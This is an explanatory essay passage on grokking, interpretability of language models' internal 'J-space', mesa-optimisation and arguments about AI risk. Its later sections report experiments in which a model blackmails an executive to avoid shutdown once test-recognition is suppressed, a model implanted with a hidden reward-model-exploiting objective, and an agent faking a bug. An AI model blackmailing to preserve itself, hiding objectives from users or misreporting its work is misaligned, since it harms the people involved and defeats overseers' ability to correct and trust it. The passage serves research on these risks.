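Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues offered a different explanation, which doesn't need weight decay, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They argue that the network first fits the training examples in the lazy regime of the neural tangent kernel, where its features barely change, and generalises later, when the features adapt to the task.

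Kumar and colleagues' simplest task was to learn the square of one weighted sum of D inputs. A network that keeps its starting features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs about D. If D is 100, that is 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. With an amount of data between the two, the lazy solution can fit the training set but fail on new examples until the features change. They therefore expected a delay only if training starts lazily, the starting features suit the task badly, and the amount of data is neither too small nor too large.

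Kumar and colleagues made training less lazy by scaling down the output of a copy of Nanda's transformer, and the delay shrank and finally vanished. They also trained a network with one hidden layer to do arithmetic modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It showed the usual delay while the total size of its weights increased, so shrinking weights cannot be the general cause of grokking.

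Their theory also accounts for an earlier result. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) had produced grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. They produced it on handwritten digits by starting with unusually large weights. Large starting weights also make training lazy, and Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on the same digits by reducing the output scale without changing the size of the weights.

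On this view, grokking looks more like a consequence of poor settings than a special ability. *Position* (2025) describes it as the behaviour of a badly initialised network. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two explanations in a formal analysis. In this analysis, the network reaches the lazy solution in a fast first phase, then moves slowly towards smaller weights in a second phase, while still fitting the data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulated only the second phase, for modular addition. The training loss was exactly zero throughout, yet circles formed and the network generalised after about 1,000 steps.

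Researchers do not yet fully agree on what explains grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that many experiments have found that the size of the weights correlates with grokking, but that it is still unclear whether one causes the other.

### Why circles

Neither explanation of the delay implies that a network should use circles to add. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the circles from maximizing the margin, which is the smallest amount, across all questions, by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong one. With very weak weight decay, the best solution has nearly the largest margin possible for weights of a given total size.

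Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer whose units square their total input. They proved that with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units and a suitable measure of weight size, every solution with the largest margin uses a single frequency in each hidden unit and includes every frequency at least once. For p = 7, this means at least 24 hidden units and the frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The table for 5 + 4 gives an idea of why using all three helps, since together their cosines give every wrong answer the same low score. Networks the researchers trained this way came close to the predicted margin and had the predicted kind of weights.

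Other solutions also get every sum right, but with a smaller margin, so the theorem explains why training favors this one. It covers only training on the complete table, so it does not explain how a network fills in missing entries or why that takes so long. It also does not describe Nanda's transformer, which used only five frequencies.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies how the frequencies arise during training. Its theory predicts that in a similar network they appear one after another, with a plateau before each, much like the patterns in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks. According to the paper, precisely why such features emerge is still an open problem.

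### Delays without neural networks

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from similar known ones. They also induced it by adding irrelevant inputs to arithmetic data.

Even a model with two weights can fit its training data long before it generalizes. Its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the target is 1. The weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10, with a weight decay of 0.001. Gradient descent brings w₁ to within about 1% of its target in 4.6 units of time. Since x₂ is always 0 in training, only weight decay reduces w₂, and it takes about 4,600 units to fall from 10 to 0.1. Until then, the model is wrong about any new input in which x₂ is not 0. Zhao defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the two times, which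 is 1,000 here. The model has no hidden units and forms no circuit, so a long delay alone is not evidence that a network has discovered a new method.

The slow part of this example takes ln(10/0.1)/0.001 units of time. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a similar formula for neural networks, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the weights' size after memorising divided by their size after generalising. In tests modulo 97, the memorising solution for multiplication was about two and a half times as large as the one for addition, and the delay was about 3,320 steps, compared with 960 for addition. On a parity task where the memorising and generalising solutions were the same size, there was no delay, as the formula predicts.

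The contrast between multiplication and addition is puzzling because, as Power and colleagues had pointed out, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The two tasks should be equally hard for a network that receives arbitrary symbols, so the difference may come from the entries for zero or from details of the experiment. The formula also assumes that the weights shrink, but they did not shrink in Kumar and colleagues' counterexample.

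Other researchers have used what they know about the circuit to shorten or eliminate the delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that restricting a network's freedom to change the length of its internal vectors, or to route information differently for different inputs, greatly shortened or eliminated the delay in modular addition. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), which covers 960 training runs, reports that the benefit of such restrictions depends on how they interact.

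### Larger models

The delay probably matters little when a language model processes its training text only once. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers. When it received new random sums at every training step, the training and test losses fell together, but when it had only 700 sums to learn from, it grokked. Even without a delay, the network learned the digits of the answer in separate, abrupt steps, much as induction heads form abruptly in language models.

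Varma and colleagues gave another reason not to expect the same curve. Grokking requires a fast memorising solution, a slow general one and nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably form at widely different speeds. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have seen grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks, although it is not confined to transformers.

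The circles may carry over to large language models better than the delay does. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites two studies that found similar periodic features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. Finding such features was only the first part of Nanda and colleagues' analysis, which took a great deal of manual work for one small network with a single task. They thought larger models would require automated methods and task-independent measures of progress.

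## What these cases allow one to infer about trained systems

Nobody told the modular-addition network to place numbers on circles, and researchers discovered how it used them only by taking it apart. Cases like this support a general argument about trained systems:

1. Training scores a network by its outputs, not by how it computes them.
2. Many internal arrangements earn the same score.
3. Which of them forms depends on the architecture, the data and the optimiser.
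4. Designers have seldom predicted which one would form.
5. To know what a trained network contains, somebody therefore has to look inside.

Some writers also conclude that networks may have goals of their own, or that nobody should trust them. Those conclusions need further premises, and some of the five steps are less certain than others.

### How well the steps hold

Training scores networks almost entirely on their outputs. Weight decay also penalises large weights. In the modular-addition experiments this penalty favoured the general method over memorising, but it does not specify a procedure. The course of training also depends on a network's current weights, because gradient descent calculates each change from them. Two networks with the same loss may therefore develop differently from then on.

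There is no doubt that many arrangements earn the same score. Some of the variety is trivial, as when two hidden units trade places. The Clock and the Pizza, however, are different ways of calculating the same sums. Networks with perfect training scores need not even agree on new inputs. Nanda's group left about 8,940 sums out of training. Each has 113 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training sums perfectly is

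113^8,940, or more than 10^18,000

and only one of them is addition.

There is also good evidence about what determines which arrangement a network learns. Zhong and colleagues could switch a network from Pizza to Clock by varying its attention, and Kumar and colleagues could make features change early or late in training by rescaling the network's output. Chance also plays a part, since the random starting weights affected which frequencies a network used.

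The weakest step is the one about prediction, because a structure that nobody planned can still be predictable. Saxe's and Karkada's groups calculated what simple networks would learn before training them. Morwani and colleagues derived the circles from a theorem, although only after others had found them. Few people attempted such calculations for most of the field's history, so their rarity is poor evidence that they are impossible.

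The conclusion therefore holds only for networks that no adequate theory covers. Every large language model is still among them.

### Looking inside a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) examines which of a model's internal contents it can put into words, and what else those contents do. The researchers, at Anthropic, studied the company's own models. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on a smaller and a larger model.

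At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and changes. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W converts the list into a score for every possible next token. To read the list at an earlier layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change there affects the final list, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

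J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

The product W·J_ℓ·h_ℓ, after rescaling, then gives each token a score at layer ℓ. This method is called the Jacobian lens because J_ℓ, a table of slopes, is a Jacobian.

Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a change in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another. The average is zero, so the lens does not pick up that direction. If another direction raises the score by about 2 in most prompts, activity along it makes the model more likely to say "spider" in general, now or later. Every token has such a direction at every layer. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the patterns that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together.

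One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. To test whether the model used it, the researchers swapped the activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant", so that values of 3 and 0 would become 0 and 3, and left everything else the same. The model then answered 6.

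They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 70% of trials, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the two answers directly, which suggests that the model computed the animal first and then used it to find the answer. If the concept swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

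The researchers also tested whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activity. Without using the lens, they estimated a direction for each intermediate concept from the average activity on prompts that implied it. Only 10% to 15% of the variation in a typical direction lay in the J-space. Yet swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also kept the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%.

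Some tasks did not depend on these directions. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
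| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after a French sentence was inserted | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for eight passages. The model must therefore also represent the language somewhere else, in a form that is good enough for writing Spanish but that it does not use to answer questions about Spanish.

Removing the ten most active directions at every position had equally selective effects. The strongest version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice exam questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

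The transformer's design doesn't specify a J-space. The researchers also found one in a model that had only learned to predict text, before any training as an assistant. The J-space is therefore a clear case of unplanned structure, and the swaps show that the model uses it.

### How far to trust the finding

The lens reads out only single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words and some concepts may not show up at all. It lists active concepts but not the relations between them. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings and do not know how a concept gets into the J-space. In another test, they replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across sixteen kinds of question. The intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between numbers succeeded least often. An older and simpler method,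 which applies W directly to the middle layers, finds much of the same structure, though less reliably in the earlier layers.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with thoughts that people can describe and control, not with processes such as adjusting one's posture. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, and their experiments do not depend on the comparison.

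Anthropic also published three invited commentaries, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but point out that the brain sustains its workspace through activity that circulates between regions, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. They also expect the brain to have neurons specialised for the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else in the model.

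The commentators differ on how surprising the result was. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors write that neither they nor the Anthropic team had expected it. Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, had already suspected that models contain something like a working memory. He reasons that a model answering a two-step question has to store the intermediate result somewhere, and that a shared format is efficient if many parts of the network produce and use the same concept. He put this in writing only after seeing the result, so it is not a documented prediction. More importantly, he reports that his team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, though he is less sure of the finer details.

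### From unplanned structure to unplanned goals

To show that a network contains unplanned structure, researchers must find a feature or procedure that nobody specified and show by experiment that altering it changes the network's behaviour. The modular-addition circles and the J-space both meet this standard. Most of the unplanned structures that researchers have found help the network do what its designers wanted.

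Training is a search for weights that score well on an objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors considered the more worrying possibility that this search could produce a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans and rates them by its own objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Their main analogy was evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who pursue many other things.

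A compact search procedure might be easier to learn than separate responses to many situations, so training could favour it. But training rewards what the network does, and two different objectives may lead to the same actions in every training situation. The network's objective could therefore differ from the intended one without lowering its score. The argument was conceptual, and Hubinger and his co-authors did not claim to have found a clear example.

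In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They could still play the game well but no longer did what the reward was meant to encourage. The behaviour alone does not show whether the network represented the end of the level as a goal or had only learned a habit of running right.

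To show that a network has learned to search, researchers would have to find candidate actions inside it, a standard for rating them, and evidence that the ratings determine its choice. To call the standard a goal, they would also have to show that it persists across situations. They have found some of these parts. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that a chess network represented moves several turns ahead and used them to choose its next move. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they replaced it with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. This is planning, but it does not show a lasting goal, because the rhyme word matters for only one line.

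Other experiments used models with implanted objectives. Researchers had trained one model to satisfy the biases it had learned to attribute to the reward models used in training, and to hide this from users. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even for a question such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. An objective can thus leave a readable trace on unrelated tasks. Because researchers implanted this objective, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

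Gurnee and colleagues also tested an ordinary model, Sonnet 4.5, in a fictional office where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never used blackmail in 180 runs, and often wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused, often on ethical grounds. Nanda notes that the intervention may work partly by stopping the model from writing that it is being tested, which would affect what it does next. Either way, the model's good behaviour in the original test depended partly on recognising that it was a test.

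### What would justify distrust

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the most far-reaching conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superhuman system built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They describe AI as grown, not crafted, because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's billions of weights but not how the resulting weights produce the model's behaviour. They argue that such a procedure will give a very capable system aims that nobody intended.

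These cases give solid evidence that a good score on the training objective is not by itself a reason to trust a system in new circumstances, whether or not the system has goals. More than 10^18,000 functions fit the sums used to train one small network, and they give different answers to other sums. Adversarial examples fool image recognisers that are otherwise accurate.

The prediction of extinction requires several further premises. Capable systems would have to (1) form stable goals, (2) have goals that differ from the intended ones in ways that matter, (3) go uncorrected because testing and inspection miss the difference or come too late, and (4) be powerful enough to overcome human resistance. The cases from Boltzmann machines to language models are mainly relevant to the first two premises, and they show only that such goals are possible, not how likely they are.

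The contrast between growing and crafting is also less sharp than the slogan suggests, because Waibel's and LeCun's groups built knowledge of speech and images into the connections of their networks. Such choices help a network learn, but its designers still can't tell from them what else it has learned.

Developers can also test a system in new situations and inspect its internals rather than rely on the training score alone, but neither method is fully reliable. The blackmail experiment shows how a test can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues warn that inspecting the J-space could miss a well-practised harmful behaviour, which might not pass through it, just as writing in Spanish does not depend on the word "Spanish" appearing there.

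### Unplanned structure can follow laws

Unplanned structure in networks may be as regular as the six-fold symmetry of a snowflake, which nobody designs but physicists can explain. NETtalk's hierarchy of letters and sounds and Nanda's circles both reappeared in networks trained from different random starting weights. The core findings about the J-space now come from models made by two companies.

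Researchers can sometimes use such regularities to predict the effects of training. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model works with concepts it might put into words, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when it isn't asked. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it to answer with reflections based on ethical principles. Then they tested it without interruptions.

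In one test, the model had to report on a task in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Suppressing the ethical concepts that had become more active raised the score back to 0.22, but made no difference to the original model. On a second test, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppression raised it only to 0.23. Nanda liked the technique but thought other theories could have suggested it too, so its success is only modest evidence for the J-space account.

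Simon and colleagues make the general case that a theory of such regularities is possible. In their view the obstacle is complexity, not secrecy, since anyone who trains a network can record every weight and every activity and repeat the experiment at will. They group the evidence for an emerging "learning mechanics" under five headings:

| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Settings that mathematicians can solve exactly | Deep linear networks |
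| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks, lazy or rich |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, sharpness at the edge of stability |
| Theories of training settings | Learning rates that carry over from small networks to large ones |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Similar representations in different models |

The work on training settings has had the clearest practical use. Some common optimisers change each weight by about the learning rate η per step, whatever the size of the slope. If a hidden unit receives n signals of size 1 and the changes all push the same way, one step alters its total input by about

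η × n

To keep this the same in a wider network, the learning rate η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width. An engineer who finds the best rate for a width of 256 would therefore divide it by 16 for a width of 4,096. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used a set of such rules, which also covers the starting weights. They chose settings on a model with 40 million weights and applied them successfully to one with 6.7 billion.

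Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to relate to mechanistic interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology. It would predict overall quantities, such as the loss or the statistics of the weights, and leave the particular mechanisms in a trained model to interpretability researchers. They hope it will give AI safety work a firmer basis and clearer terms. But a theory that predicts a language model's loss to three decimal places could still leave open whether the model has a goal. The five lines of evidence are therefore stronger against the claim that trained networks are beyond science than against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

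The paper set off an online debate among researchers interested in AI safety. One critic welcomed it but doubted its stronger claims, and complained that theorists had lowered their ambitions so far that the result was no longer interesting. A defender compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when physicists could not yet fully explain the sun but were developing the tools to do so. The critic replied that physicists then already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, while learning theory had scaling laws and some instructive limits but no comparable account of how gradient descent produces capable systems.

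A few days later the same critic partly retracted this judgement, admitting that he had been too harsh. He had credited the rules for transferring learning rates to one exceptional researcher. On rereading the literature, he found that they had grown out of several years of work by different groups on very wide networks, with testable predictions that held up in practice, and he accepted this as cumulative progress. He still thought it far from established that a theory would explain why networks generalise, why particular designs work or which features a network learns. The last question matters most for judging what a trained system contains.

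### Failures that few people publish

Famous neural networks are not a fair sample of the networks that people have trained. NETtalk and GPT-3 are well known because they worked. Suppose that researchers try 200 ideas and 20 of them work better than anyone expected. If they publish 18 of these successes and only 18 of the other 180 results, half of the published results are successes, compared with a tenth of the attempts. This bias also occurs in practice. Bengio's group remarked that few people published the early failures of deep networks.

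Selection of this kind undermines the claim that networks usually do better than expected. It has much less effect on the claim that they can contain unplanned structure, since a few well-tested cases are enough to support that. It also affects experiments with their own controls less. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained the same networks on true and random labels, and their comparison did not depend on how many other networks had failed.

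Interpretability research has a similar problem. People prefer to publish features they can understand, and these may not be typical of the rest of the network. Elman and Zipser found many units they could not describe, and most of Zhong and colleagues' successful transformers failed the strict test for circles.

### Bounds are not forecasts

When networks make fewer errors than a valid bound allows, this shows that the bound is loose. It is not surprising, however often it happens, because a bound is an upper limit on the error rate and not an estimate of it. Dziugaite and Roy's network, for example, made far fewer errors than their bound of 16.1% allowed, but nobody had predicted an error rate of 16.1%.

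A result can be a real surprise only if someone made a forecast that could have been wrong in either direction, or at least stated an expectation. Researchers who set learning rates to stay below the edge of stability had such an expectation, as did LeCun's group when it decided against a fully connected network for reading digits.

Past surprises also do not show whether the next one will favor neural networks, because some went against them. Adversarial examples revealed a weakness in systems that had just won competitions, error signals vanished in deep networks, and hidden Markov models were not displaced from speech recognition through the 1990s. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws misled developers about model size.

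Someone who has been too pessimistic several times will probably become more optimistic, which makes a disappointment more likely next time even if networks keep improving at the same rate. A forecast has to rest on measurements or a theory that apply to the system being forecast. OpenAI, for example, forecast GPT-4's loss from measurements of smaller models.
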